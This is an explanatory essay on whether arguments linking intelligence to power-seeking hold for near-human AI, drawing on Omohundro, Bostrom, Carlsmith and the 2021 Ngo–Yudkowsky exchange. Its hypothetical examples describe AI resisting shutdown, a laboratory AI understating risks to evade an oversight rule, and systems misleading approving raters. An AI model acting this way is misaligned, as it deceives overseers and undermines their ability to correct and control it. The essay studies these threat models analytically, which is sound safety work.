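# Does the link between intelligence and power-seeking hold near human level, and can AI of limited capability be trusted?

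## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a sufficiently intelligent machine with almost any goal would try to gain power. It would resist shutdown, gather resources and guard its goal against change, because each would help it reach that goal. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gave an early version of the argument, and *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) developed it into two general theses about intelligence and goals. Bostrom wrote mainly about machines far more capable than any person. Researchers disagree about whether the argument also holds for machines at human level or moderately above it.

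The disagreement matters in practice. Suppose a laboratory has a system that does research about as well as a good scientist. The laboratory expects to be able to build a much stronger system but does not know how to make it safe, so it proposes to have the present system work on that problem first. Before relying on the results, somebody has to decide whether to trust the system to work honestly and to stop when told. Because a system too weak to be dangerous may also be too weak to help, the plan needs a limited-capability regime, a range of ability from roughly human level to moderately above it in which a system is useful for hard work but could not easily overpower humanity.

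People arguing over such a plan often treat three questions as one. How closely are intelligence and power-seeking linked at a given level of ability? Do arguments about unlimited intelligence apply to limited intelligence? Does the absence of visible power-seeking at one level justify trust, either at that level or at the next one up? Answering one question does not settle the others. Arguments about unlimited intelligence might fail for near-human machines, but those machines might still seek power because they learned to from human writing or because training rewarded it. Or a system might show no sign of power-seeking because it could not get away with it. Its clean record would then be fair evidence of how it will behave next week, but poor evidence of how a stronger successor would behave.

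### Definitions

"Intelligence" is the most troublesome term because the sources define it differently. Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", so a chemist who finds a shorter route to a compound shows intelligence, whatever the compound is for. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses the word for a loose cluster of abilities such as learning, planning, communicating and remembering, and expressly not for success at achieving objectives. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) defines an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. Every intelligent system then pursues goals by definition, which settles half of the link with power-seeking in advance. Carlsmith's looser sense is better for asking how strong the link is, because it leaves the link open to evidence.

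Goal-directedness is the extent to which a system behaves as it does because it chooses actions for their outcomes. A traveller who buys a ticket to New York, checks the departure time and gets up early to pack shows a good deal of it. A thermostat shows almost none, since it reacts to temperature without any model of what its reaction will lead to. Some cases in between are unclear. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, as a planner, but leaves open whether AlphaStar, which carries out long and flexible strategies in the video game StarCraft, represents the distant consequences of its moves at all.

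A mind is consequentialist to the extent that it chooses actions by searching for ones whose predicted results score well. Here the term describes the mind's internal mechanism, and is separate from consequentialism in ethics, which is a theory of right action. A clear example is a chess program that tries out moves on an internal board, scores the positions they lead to and plays the best one.

Carlsmith uses "power" to mean, roughly, whatever would be useful in a particular setting to many kinds of agents with many different aims. A system seeks power when it gains or keeps resources, influence, options or continued operation beyond what its principals, the people it works for, have allowed. A coding assistant seeks power in this sense if it comes across a password and uses it to take more computing time without asking, but not if it asks for the time and gets it.

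To seek power as a means to other goals, a system needs skill, the ability to plan, and what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. A system has strategic awareness if its model of the world lets it predict, about as well as people can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off. AlphaGo plans ahead and plays at a superhuman level, but it models only the game, so getting better at Go would not lead it to resist being turned off. Ability in a single domain can therefore rise a long way without any power-seeking, and the dispute is about systems that model the wider world and the people in it.

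The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. In Bostrom's examples, one machine cares only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay and another only about calculating digits of pi. The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving a machine a chosen goal is easy. He also allows for exceptions, because a very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. *Arguing Orthogonality, published form* defends a narrower version and treats human-level machines separately. It argues that if people can build such machines at all, they can build them with an extremely broad range of goals.

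None of this settles which goals real training will produce. In their review *Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) credit this objection to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argues that safety depends on the goals future systems actually acquire, and that human intentions, training material and the limits of the technology will constrain those goals. They also discuss another objection, from the philosophers Müller and Cannon, who think a machine with general intelligence would reflect on its goals and might not keep an arbitrary one. The reviewers reply that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way. This reply seems right, but it shows only that dangerous goals can survive at human level, and we can infer little from it about how common they would be.

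Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful, including power. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system whose only goal is to prove theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers that search for proofs. A machine built to count sand could also use money. An agent can find a means useful without being inclined to pursue it. Omohundro used the word "drives" for tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom disliked the word. Filing a tax return serves most of the aims a person might have, but people don't have a drive to do it.

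### The classic argument in steps

Put together from Omohundro and Bostrom, the argument runs as follows.

1. A system has a final goal that reaches some way into the future, and it chooses actions that further the goal.
2. The goal may be almost anything, since intelligence does not bring good goals with it.
3. For nearly all such goals it helps to go on running, to keep the goal unchanged, to become more capable and to hold more resources.
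4. The system recognises that these things would help. *This assumes capability:* Bostrom holds that the likelihood of recognition rises with intelligence, and for that reason concentrates on an agent whose reasoning far exceeds any human's.
5. The system follows the goal consistently, without rival habits or aims getting in the way. *In Omohundro's version this assumes very high capability:* a machine that examines and rewrites itself removes its own irrationalities, and the limit of the process is a perfectly rational economic agent.
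6. Taking more power than people allow is worth the cost and the risk. *This assumes very high capability,* or at least cheap ways of getting resources and no rivals of similar strength.
7. The attempt succeeds, and people cannot reverse it. *This assumes very high capability,* enough for a decisive advantage over everyone else.

Recognition is the least demanding of the marked steps. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the argument to the point that a chess-playing robot cannot play chess once somebody turns it off. Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding this or explaining it to his friends. If a child can follow the reasoning, a machine of human level can too. Following the argument when someone explains it is easier than thinking of it unprompted in the middle of a task, and a system that can write out a plan for avoiding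 shutdown may not use that plan to choose its actions.

The condition that acquiring resources be worthwhile is much harder to meet. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it might keep acquiring resources to recount the paperclips, because each count makes it slightly surer that it succeeded. He says this happens if the agent gives up nothing that matters to it by acquiring the resources. He grants that an agent without the technology to acquire resources easily may often find it not worth the investment, and that the same may hold for an agent among competitors of similar power. Both descriptions fit a near-human system that works under supervision in a world run by people. However, these limits discourage large seizures of power more than small ones. Such a system may lose very little by keeping a process running after its job is done, or by widening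 a permission that nobody checks.

Idealisation enters at the consistency step. An agent is coherent if its choices are consistent enough to be described as the pursuit of a single stable set of preferences. Omohundro argued that advanced machines would move towards coherence. Bostrom is more cautious, and points out that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little by them if it never meets a bookmaker shrewd enough to exploit them. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* of the same year, finds a different idealisation in the book, where Bostrom seems to suppose that a superintelligent machine could have final goals so stable and overwhelming that nothing else competes with them. The claim that such a machine could exist is modest, and it does not imply that a near-human machine trained on a mixture of tasks would be one.

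A limit argument is about how an agent behaves as its intelligence grows without bound, or when it acts optimally. Omohundro's consistency step is a limit argument. Carlsmith shows that the worry about power-seeking does not have to rest on one. The planners in his version only need to plan with strategic awareness and outdo the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They need not maximise anything, plan in all circumstances, or have simple, long-term or constant objectives. Evidence that real machines fall short of perfect rationality therefore weakens Omohundro's argument but not Carlsmith's. Carlsmith also doubts that any single threshold of capability is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

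### Idealisations and the cases they leave out

An idealisation is a description that deliberately leaves something out. Elementary physics, for example, often treats surfaces as frictionless. A puck that slides onto a frictionless surface at 10 metres per second keeps that speed forever. On real ice, with a friction coefficient of 0.02, the puck is still moving at about 9.8 metres per second after ten metres, so the ideal law is off by two per cent. On carpet, with a coefficient of 0.5, the puck has slowed to about 1.4 metres per second over the same distance and is about to stop. The idealisation is useful on ice because friction there is small, its effect shrinks smoothly as friction decreases, and a physicist can measure the friction and predict the error.

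Friction can also make the ideal law qualitatively wrong. On a frictionless slope, a wooden block slides down however gentle the incline. A real block with a coefficient of static friction of 0.4 stays still until the slope reaches about 22 degrees, then slides. Someone who saw it stay still at 10, 15 and 20 degrees and extrapolated from that would wrongly predict that it would stay still at 25.

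In a machine, limited foresight, competing habits, human oversight and the chance of getting caught act like friction. If they only reduce power-seeking, a limit argument gets the direction right but overstates the amount. If they prevent power-seeking entirely up to some level of ability, the argument is misleading below that level and correct above it, and good behaviour below the level is a poor guide to behaviour above it. Unlike physicists measuring friction, AI researchers have no comparably settled way to measure how far a trained system departs from perfectly pursuing a goal.

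### The exchange of 2021

The most direct debate on these questions was a September 2021 text chat between Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, moderated by Nate Soares. They began with a plan much like the laboratory's. Ngo agreed that it would be very hard to align arbitrarily capable AIs, or make them reliably do what their designers intend. He was more hopeful because AIs would at some point be doing most of the work, and he suggested that systems not yet inclined to take over the world could make progress on alignment. Yudkowsky replied that such work would itself mean operating in extremely dangerous regimes.

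They were closer on the lowest part of the range than this suggests. Yudkowsky usually regards the gap in intelligence between a "village idiot" and Einstein as very narrow, but here he thought it made a structural difference. A machine at the lower level, trained only on fields like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world; he had more concern about the Einstein level. Ngo wanted to know how far above human level a system trained only to answer questions and understand the world could go before it decided to take the world over. (Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any one of his replies as his main idea, since what he argues depends on where the other person is stuck.)

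Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about idealisation. In a later session of their discussion, Ngo said that the messiness of the real world makes high-level abstractions such as consequentialism predictably less applicable. Yudkowsky answered that "good abstractions still apply, just with some messiness around them." He had earlier compared doubters to someone who thinks an engine can escape the laws of thermodynamics because it is not an ideal Carnot engine. People, he said, are only rough consequentialists, yet a person can get food in very different environments, so something in them must in effect be searching for movements that end in food. The engine comparison supports him up to a point. No real engine working between two given temperatures can beat Carnot's efficiency, so the ideal case does constrain real ones. But Carnot's formula does not show how far a real engine falls short of that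 limit, and someone deciding whether to trust a near-human system needs to know how far that system falls short of the ideal.

Soares, who was listening to the exchange, put the crux in two ways. The first was whether "non-scary cognition" could end the period of acute risk by performing what the exchange calls a pivotal act, a use of AI that ends the period in which someone else could build an uncontrollable AI. The second was whether to expect "a longish regime of pre-scary cognition" that people can study, and learn to align, well enough to align the scary kind readily when it arrives. The second version requires that this stage last and that what people learn in it carry over to the next. If the stage were long but its lessons did not carry over, the first version would still be open, since the systems of that stage might perform the pivotal act themselves.

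Yudkowsky thinks hard problems can be solved only by the kind of search over outcomes that also finds routes to power, so a system able to give decisive help is already dangerous. Ngo thinks that, near human level, a machine's understanding of the world can be much stronger than its tendency to pursue large aims over long periods. Others doubt that greater intelligence has to bring single-minded pursuit of goals at all. Bales and colleagues cite one of them, Eric Drexler, for the claim that advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense is both possible and desirable.

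## The view that hard problems call for dangerous goal pursuit

In a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Ngo hoped for AIs with great understanding and little agency. Yudkowsky replied that such AIs would contradict his picture of the minds current research is likely to find, because he saw a link between hard problems and search. Soares holds much the same view, and has added an argument for why the good behaviour of weaker systems would not last.

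Both men make claims about what happens by default. Yudkowsky said that his model of intelligence rules out very little, and someone with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. He expects trouble because the methods people find first will probably not be the ones in the textbook.

### Solving a problem by search

Solving a problem means finding an action *a* whose result, *f(a)*, gets a high score, *s(f(a))*. For an engineer designing a bridge, the action is a design, the result is how the finished bridge bears wind and traffic, and the score rises with strength and falls with cost. The function *f* stands for the real world, which is complicated, so even a simple score can require a complicated action. Yudkowsky used this to explain why a book of regulations is a poor substitute for a mind that observes its surroundings and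 searches for actions itself. To get equally good results, the book would need an unmanageable number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that".

Yudkowsky deliberately left thoughts and wishes out of this account. He has asked people to picture a paperclip maximiser as a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips later. The machine has no mind, but if killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, it will emit the outputs that kill them. He concluded that the danger comes from strong, effective search, and that the details of how a system plans matter much less.

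The time machine is an extreme case because it finds every route that exists, including routes that depend on luck. Yudkowsky noted that even a superintelligence could not do that, because it could not pick the winning ticket in a fair lottery. So the thought experiment shows that harmful routes to an innocent goal exist, but not that a searcher of roughly human ability would find them or prefer them to harmless ones.

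Yudkowsky used his comparison with heat engines to get from the ideal case to real minds. Every heat engine gets its work from heat flowing from a hot place to a colder one, and friction and leaks only reduce that work. Similarly, he said, what humans do works only insofar as it resembles consequentialism, so a person's muddle and inconsistency are like the leaks. If he is right, training a system to do better on hard problems will tend to strengthen the searching part, because that part produces the successes.

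In his notes on the exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Soares applied the same idea to plans. Somebody who trades five oranges for two apples, and then the two apples for four oranges, has lost an orange and gained nothing, because one step undid part of another. He said plans work to the extent that their steps reinforce each other, like the light in a laser. He also described a plan for founding a company that would bring its owner wealth and acclaim nearly every time anyone followed it, whatever competitors did. It would have to include ways of noticing obstacles and getting round them, and Soares thought it would be alarming whatever kind of mind had written it.

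Soares intended the link between success and consequentialism to sound nearly tautological. This makes it hard to refute, but as he pointed out, nobody can deduce from it which result a successful plan will aim at. It also applies fully only to plans that must succeed against resistance, and much useful work, such as translating a manual, meets hardly any.

### Red cars and blue cars

People often ask why researchers can't build an AI that can do one thing but not another. Yudkowsky answers by comparing this to driving cars of different colors. He argues that a system that drives red cars very well will also have the basic ability to drive blue ones, even if it never practised on them. The two tasks have so much in common that whatever training finds for red cars will be very close to what blue cars require. Researchers can try to make the system refuse to drive blue cars, but it will still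 have the ability.

Yudkowsky argues that training would find the general skill because a hard problem breaks up into many subproblems, and one set of overlapping patterns covering all of them is easier to come across than a separate solution for each. His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for skills such as chipping flint handaxes and outwitting one another, never for building nuclear power plants, yet it produced brains that can build them. He also cited his old debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who had expected AI to need separate training in many specific fields. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had a simpler architecture and generalised more widely than even Yudkowsky had argued for.

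In a later session, Ngo proposed that people remain effective in new environments only because they can reflect on their own aims, or because the new environments strongly resemble the old. Yudkowsky disagreed. He said that the brain is large but the structure that explains why it works is small, and that a simple pattern can carry over between situations that are only weakly similar. In arithmetic, for example, learning to carry lets a child add numbers of any length, including 57 and 68, which a memorised table of sums up to twenty would not cover. The rule is also shorter than the table. Yudkowsky's own example was that humans evolved on the savannah and yet went to the moon.

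The car comparison is persuasive largely because colour has nothing to do with driving. It cannot settle the point in dispute, which is whether proving theorems and manipulating one's overseers are as similar as driving a red car and driving a blue one. Yudkowsky's own examples suggest that some hard tasks are further from dangerous abilities than others. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, solved a problem he had expected superintelligences to solve, and it lacked general intelligence. He admitted that he could not have foreseen this. He said that if designing tiny machines out of proteins posed no new kind of challenge, people might safely do that with a successor to AlphaFold too. He doubted that it would be so easy, but his doubt is a judgement about two particular tasks, and someone who knew more about them could correct it.

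### Pursuing outcomes without thinking about them

One objection is that many effective systems don't seem to search for anything. Ngo raised the example of the visual cortex, the part of the brain that recognises objects, and Yudkowsky agreed that it may do little or no searching. But he argued that a cat as a whole does find movements that lead to a caught mouse, since it still catches the mouse when the mouse starts in different places. When the cat misses, many parts of its brain adjust slightly. On later hunts it simply uses the adjusted parts, which all help it catch the mouse because past hunts shaped them to do so. Someone who inspected the cat neuron by neuron might find no search, because much of the searching happened earlier, during learning and evolution.

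Yudkowsky says that people, too, can steer towards results without realising it. Ngo mentioned the instinct not to kill, which people seldom think of as a means to some result. Yudkowsky replied that people's thinking still has a consequentialist structure, and that they don't know themselves well enough to see how such concepts steer them. By the same reasoning, an AI could steer towards a result without having a concept of a goal, and a researcher who looked for an explicit plan inside it might not find one.

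In November 2023 Soares, posting as So8res, defined this idea by behaviour alone. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, he says that an AI "wants" an outcome in the behaviourist sense if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start talking as though it had goals. Soares claims that this kind of wanting and the ability to do long, difficult tasks are more or less the same fact, because a long real-world task is full of surprises that the system has to get past.

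In an earlier comment, which a participant quotes in the thread under *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares argues that people can't avoid the problem on long tasks by having an AI write out a complete plan for them to check before anyone acts on it. Suppose a research project takes twenty experiments, each with three possible results, and the right next step always depends on the results so far. A complete plan would need about 3.5 billion (3²⁰) branches, while a researcher who waits for each result has to respond to only twenty. For the same reason, no chess program can print out all its moves before the game begins. On a long project, people would therefore have to rely on a system that keeps making choices as results come in, and Soares concludes that they have to align this running system.

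The cat example makes it plausible that goal-directed behaviour can be common and hard to see from the inside, but it is less useful as evidence of danger. Learned patterns work well in circumstances like those that shaped them, and a cat that has caught a thousand mice will not work out how to stop its owner from putting a bell on it. Yudkowsky partly concedes this when he says that humans do more explicit searching than cats, and that this is part of why humans have spaceships. A system that mostly replays patterns from training may well seek power in familiar ways if its training contained examples. The more inventive kinds of power-seeking that the classic argument is about seem to require planning.

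### What Yudkowsky conceded

Yudkowsky's largest concession was that he thought it plausible that people could build an AI mathematician that was superhuman at formal theorem-proving but not agentic. It might, for instance, prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, by combining a vast memory of shallow patterns with a deep search, without understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. He was not sure this would work, because human mathematicians pursue goals when they prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones, and the machine would need some outer program to direct its search. But he thought this program might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself.

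The proofs in this example have two properties that most research lacks. A computer can check them, so the machine need not convince anybody. They also describe no physical objects, so the machine need not model the world. Yudkowsky considered science more dangerous because it requires hypotheses about the real world, and usually experiments, which a scientist chooses by thinking about their consequences. He called a system that only analyses data it had no part in producing, such as records from a particle collider, "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science".

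He said that a system at the level of a "village idiot" would probably not destroy the world, provided Ngo was right about what was going on inside it. He worried more about the Einstein level because he thought the quirks that make people poor examples of consequentialism begin to fade among the most able people. He observed that John von Neumann knew about utility functions, which score outcomes by how much an agent prefers them, and helped to generalise them. Von Neumann also had political opinions and did not spend all his ability on technical work. One exceptional man is weak evidence for a trend, and von Neumann's interest in the mathematics of choice does not show that his own choices were unusually consistent.

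Ngo also described an agent that does excellent experimental work for a few hours or days but loses track of what it is doing over a week or a month. Yudkowsky agreed that one obvious way to reduce the danger is to limit how far back a system can attend, and to raise the limit slowly and only as far as the problem requires. But he did not think such tactics would make the system safe, even in combination. Information about earlier events can get past the limit through anything those events have affected. Limits set in training may not hold either. He recalled that a language model, TransformerXL, had trained on stretches of about 380 units of text and then worked on stretches of about 4,000.

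Together, these concessions mean that the danger depends on the kind of work as well as the level of ability. A superhuman theorem prover might be fairly safe, while a much less capable system that runs a laboratory for months might not be. Yudkowsky's general reservation was that he could not think of a pivotal act that needed only the safer kinds of work.

### Soares on why good behaviour would not last

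Soares argues that even if a system with general abilities has behaved well so far, its capabilities will generalise further than its alignment, meaning that they will carry over better to situations unlike those in training. His reason is that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, much as counting apples and counting money teach the same arithmetic. He pictures these lessons as a basin towards which systems slide from many starting points. But the basin leaves open which goal the abilities will serve, and nothing pulls that goal as strongly towards the one the designers wanted. Similarly, a chemist will learn from failed experiments that her beliefs about chemistry are false, but not that she is putting true beliefs to a bad use.

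The supporting example is again evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on more of their genes, and for a long time hunger and sexual desire served that end well enough. Once people could understand reproduction, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and have sex for the sake of their genes. Their abilities had extended to new fields, but their desires no longer matched the "aim" of natural selection.

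Soares invents a company called OpenMind to show how this might look from the inside. Its staff train an AI in many games and simulated worlds. They teach it to let certain characters remove it from a game, and they find that it answers moral questions as well as it answers any others. They conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities begin to work in fields far from its training, such as bioengineering and psychology. It still avoids wishful thinking, as it was taught, because clear thinking is useful everywhere, but it no longer accepts shutdown, because it can now see that staying on would serve whatever it is pursuing. Soares calls this transition a "sharp left turn", and in a later post he explained why he thought existing research was neglecting it.

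On this view, the transition is abrupt because the same change makes the system dangerous and reveals that its good behaviour was shallow. The system does not have to rewrite its own code for this to happen, since, as Soares points out, humans outstripped the other animals without understanding or controlling their own brains. If he is right, people will reach the dangerous level of capability with methods they could test only on less capable systems.

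But Soares makes two separate claims: that training to accept shutdown will weaken as ability spreads to new fields, and that this spread will be sudden. The first could be true without the second. If ability spread gradually, over many versions of a system, the training would probably fail in small ways first, and researchers could study the failures. A sharp turn requires a sudden jump in ability. Soares's evidence for such a jump is that human machines far surpass other animals in, for example, airspeed and altitude. That rise was sudden by the standards of evolution but took people many generations, and it is unclear which timescale applies to AI. Soares also accepts that human designers can foresee the problem and adjust their training, which natural selection could not do.

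Soares says he would not count a model's skill at answering moral questions as much evidence against him. This is fair, because a system can know what its overseers approve of without caring about it. He admits that people who are sceptical now will probably remain so until it is too late, because most of the early evidence he expects has already appeared. He could imagine changing his mind if researchers came to understand intelligence better, or if systems passed certain thresholds of capability without a sharp turn, but he does not say which thresholds. His claim is therefore hard to test while AI capability is limited, and although it gives laboratories a reason to distrust a system's good record, they have little basis for judging how strong that reason is.

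### From searching inside a task to searching over the overseers

A satellite navigation system searches through thousands of routes, and nobody expects it to deceive the driver, so effective search within a task is not enough for power-seeking. An AI might instead run a chemistry laboratory, with the job of developing a better battery. The staff forbid experiments at night, when nobody is there to watch. The AI could get more done by ordering the experiments more cleverly, by asking the staff to relax the rule, or by understating a risk so that they relax the rule. If it understated the risk, it would be treating the staff as one more part of the problem. Several other things would have to be true before it did that.

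The AI must have strategic awareness, which in this case means understanding the staff and how they affect its work. The navigation system lacks this. Yudkowsky argued that active science tends to involve a model of the world, and that training might produce a system that models itself if doing so was even slightly useful. Ngo doubted that this would happen by accident. The point is largely moot for language models, because they learn from human writing, which is full of people and their motives.

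The score must also depend on something the overseers can affect. A false statement to a mathematician does not improve a proof that a computer will check, but in the laboratory the night rule directly reduces the number of experiments. Soares extended his laser comparison to cover this. A plan that hits a distant target has to refocus its beam in fog and redirect it when mirrors get in the way. People who switch the system off or try to change its aim are similar obstacles, but they are the only ones the designers want it not to overcome. Yudkowsky compared this to how people who want money will look for a way round a regulation that blocks one way of making it. The comparison is a good one, although many such people also obey regulations they could evade.

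Designers might try to keep the AI's search from affecting the world directly by having it only propose plans, which people then carry out. Yudkowsky allowed that a planner that dealt only with hypothetical situations would be noticeably less dangerous, if anyone managed to build it. But someone could give it a description of the actual world, and one more line of code would turn its proposals into actions. If the designers train it by rewarding plans that people approve, it searches for approval, and misleading those people is one way to get it. This last argument seems to me the strongest the defenders offer, because it applies to a common way of training and does not assume enormous intelligence.

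The AI must also keep its objective when the people in charge want it to have a different one. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made this point in the comments on *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. If a system finds good ways to achieve X when asked for X, and Y when asked for Y, then its users control what it "wants" by changing the request. The usual arguments about risk assume that people can neither control what the system wants nor test it. He objected that Soares's argument relies on using "wants" in two different senses. Another commenter imagined an AI working towards a six-month objective while a person rated each hour of its work. Such a system might learn to do what the rater thinks sensible without caring about the distant result, though it might perform somewhat worse.

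A participant who sided with Soares answered that wanting comes in degrees, and that whether people can see and control what a system wants is a separate question. He added that if a system's written reasoning stayed faithful to its real reasoning up to human level and beyond, the outlook would be fairly good. This concedes that a strongly goal-directed system could still be safe to use. Christiano thought that a system which earns high reward in many different settings is particularly likely to want reward itself, or something that regularly goes with it. Such a goal would stay the same whatever the system was asked to do, so the same danger could still arise even if Christiano's objection to Soares is correct.

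Doing research may also push an AI against the limits its designers set. In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Holden Karnofsky summarises Soares as holding that there are deep reasons why training an AI to do important scientific research would be dangerous. A comment on the piece suggests how this might happen. Good researchers who hit a dead end ask why they wanted a result in the first place and how else they could get it. An AI that applied the same habit to its instructions would tend to find loopholes in them. The commenter gave this argument much less weight than Soares does. Research does reward this habit, though, and experimenters could test whether an AI that learns it on research problems also applies it to its instructions.

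Finally, the system has to expect deceiving its overseers to work better than being honest. Yudkowsky said that a strong superintelligence would not miss a strategy that people can see, but a system near human level might miss it, or might see it and predict that the staff would catch the lie. Ngo asked whether training could produce a system that spent 99 per cent of its time on the problem and one per cent on manipulating people. Yudkowsky replied that one per cent would be lethal in a machine able to design nanotechnology. But if the battery researcher spent one per cent of its effort this way, it might produce a few misleading risk assessments and run some experiments at night, and the outcome would depend on whether anyone at the laboratory checked the logs.

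## The view that understanding can run ahead of agency near human level

Ngo accepted much of what Yudkowsky said about search. He agreed that a highly consequentialist system is very dangerous, and that people would have to reason about extremely capable AI mainly from the work it does, because they could say little about how it does it. He disagreed about the order of events, expecting AIs to become strongly superhuman at understanding the world before they became strongly superhuman at seeking power. He also thought that work such as alignment research draws mostly on understanding. If so, there would be a part of the limited-capability regime in which a system could answer very hard questions but would have little inclination, or ability, to pursue large aims of its own.

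Ngo used "agency" to mean large-scale motivations together with the ability to pursue them over long periods. A political scientist may understand elections better than any candidate but have no wish to hold office, and someone who badly wants office may be unable to stick to a plan for a month. Neither is much of a threat to the government. Ngo thought the first AIs above human level might lack both the motivations and the persistence.

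### The skills that make up agency

Ngo said that running a company takes coherence over long periods, long-term memory, motivation and the ability to think about one's own thinking. He thought mathematics was much more a matter of recognising patterns. Training strengthens whatever improves the score, so developers who reward only good answers may never produce the traits needed to run a company. For example, an AI marked separately on each of a million questions would not score higher by remembering its earlier goals or caring about what happens next year.

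Ngo gave the same explanation for his imagined agent that does good experimental work for days but loses track of it over weeks. The agent reasons in general and powerful ways over short periods, but nobody trained it in long-term memory, which is a specific skill. Its designers could train it where a long attention span brings no benefit, so they would not have to limit its attention by hand.

The protection this gives depends on how far abilities stretch beyond the conditions of training. The tenfold stretch shown by TransformerXL did not surprise Ngo. Yudkowsky said that a hundredfold stretch would not surprise him; Ngo said it would surprise him a little, though he assumed it would happen eventually. With a tenfold stretch, an agent trained on eight-hour tasks could work for two working weeks, but it might still need people to restart it and remind it of its purpose. With a hundredfold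 stretch, it could work for about five months and see a long project through.

Ngo also thought that the ability to reason about affecting the world comes in degrees, and that good science needs much less of it than running a company does. Yudkowsky replied that the amount matters less than the underlying facilities. He said that asking people in the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine is not much different from asking them for a hundred million. This objection is good when almost all the difficulty lies in acquiring an ability at all. It is weaker for memory and persistence, because getting an agent to work for an hour is not most of the work of getting it to work for a year.

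Ngo later described general intelligence in a way that is in tension with his thesis. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a podcast interview, he told Filan that it could be thought of as coping with a wide range of environments, learning a new task from a couple of demonstrations, or acting coherently over days, weeks or months. He thought these were connected because in each case a system cannot rely on memorised rules of thumb and has to get more out of less. If so, improving an AI's grasp of unfamiliar problems should also make it somewhat more coherent over long periods. The connection could still be loose enough for understanding to run some years ahead of agency, and it has no obvious bearing on the system's goals.

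The record of AI up to 2021 favoured Ngo. Programs had mastered chess, Go, StarCraft and protein folding while remaining far less general than people had expected. GPT-3 could do a range of reasoning tasks but was not very agentic. Ngo expected this pattern to continue until AIs were superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of scientific research. Yudkowsky had already granted that this was plausible for proving theorems.

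Yudkowsky saw GPT-3 as a huge store of shallow patterns, and he suspected that enlarging the same design would not produce general intelligence because the design was not agentic. Ngo saw a continuous spectrum between shallow patterns and understanding. He argued that to memorise more and more patterns, a system has to start understanding them abstractly and inferring some parts from others. For example, a program that predicts the last page of detective stories will do better if it keeps track of who was in the house. Ngo admitted that he had adopted this view only after the GPT models appeared, and that his earlier view had been closer to Yudkowsky's. He also said he would have been significantly less optimistic if language models could learn to reason only after training in complex environments by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward.

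### Traits that evolution joined

Humans are the only highly intelligent creatures we know of, and many of them want power. Ngo offered three reasons why this combination might be unique to humans.

Human ancestors lived in a harsh environment where they "had to run around surviving all day, rather than solving maths problems". Selection shaped their brains largely for getting food, allies and control of the tribe, and very little for science. Ngo concluded that an AI as good at science as Einstein would be significantly easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky agreed that this was literally true in a broad sense, but said that anyone who doesn't know what the two abilities have in common will overestimate how good an AI can get at science without also getting good at taking over the world.

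Genes also pass on little information. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in roughly 750 megabytes, and none of them record what a parent learned at school. Each child has to learn it again, and Ngo argued that this made humans more agentic than they would otherwise have been. Engineers, by contrast, can copy everything a trained neural network has learned. For GPT-3, that means making an exact copy of its 175 billion adjustable numbers. Yudkowsky called the claim about humans indisputable. But he also accepted that inheriting so little information is one reason humans generalise so well, so the point only partly helps Ngo's case. An AI that never had to relearn the world may have less drive, but it may also be worse at the unfamiliar problems that make research hard.

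Ngo's remaining reason was that ancestral groups rewarded members who gained power. He suggested that humans want to take over the world mainly because doing so resembles taking over a tribe. Yudkowsky said this was not the only reason, and Ngo agreed. Yudkowsky remarked that eliminating five reasons why something would go wrong doesn't help much if two harder ones remain. One reason that still stands is that power is useful for many goals, which is the basis of instrumental convergence. The evolutionary argument therefore suggests that an AI is less likely to want power for its own sake, but it doesn't settle whether an AI would want power as a means to other goals. An AI could also learn some of these evolved motives from human writing.

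Yudkowsky said that people who don't know how theorem-proving works think its component abilities are more separate than they are. Ngo answered that people who don't know the mechanisms also tend to lump distinct abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who knew nothing of eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that any thinking being must both see and hear. Neither bias helps us judge how separate two particular abilities are until somebody studies how they work.

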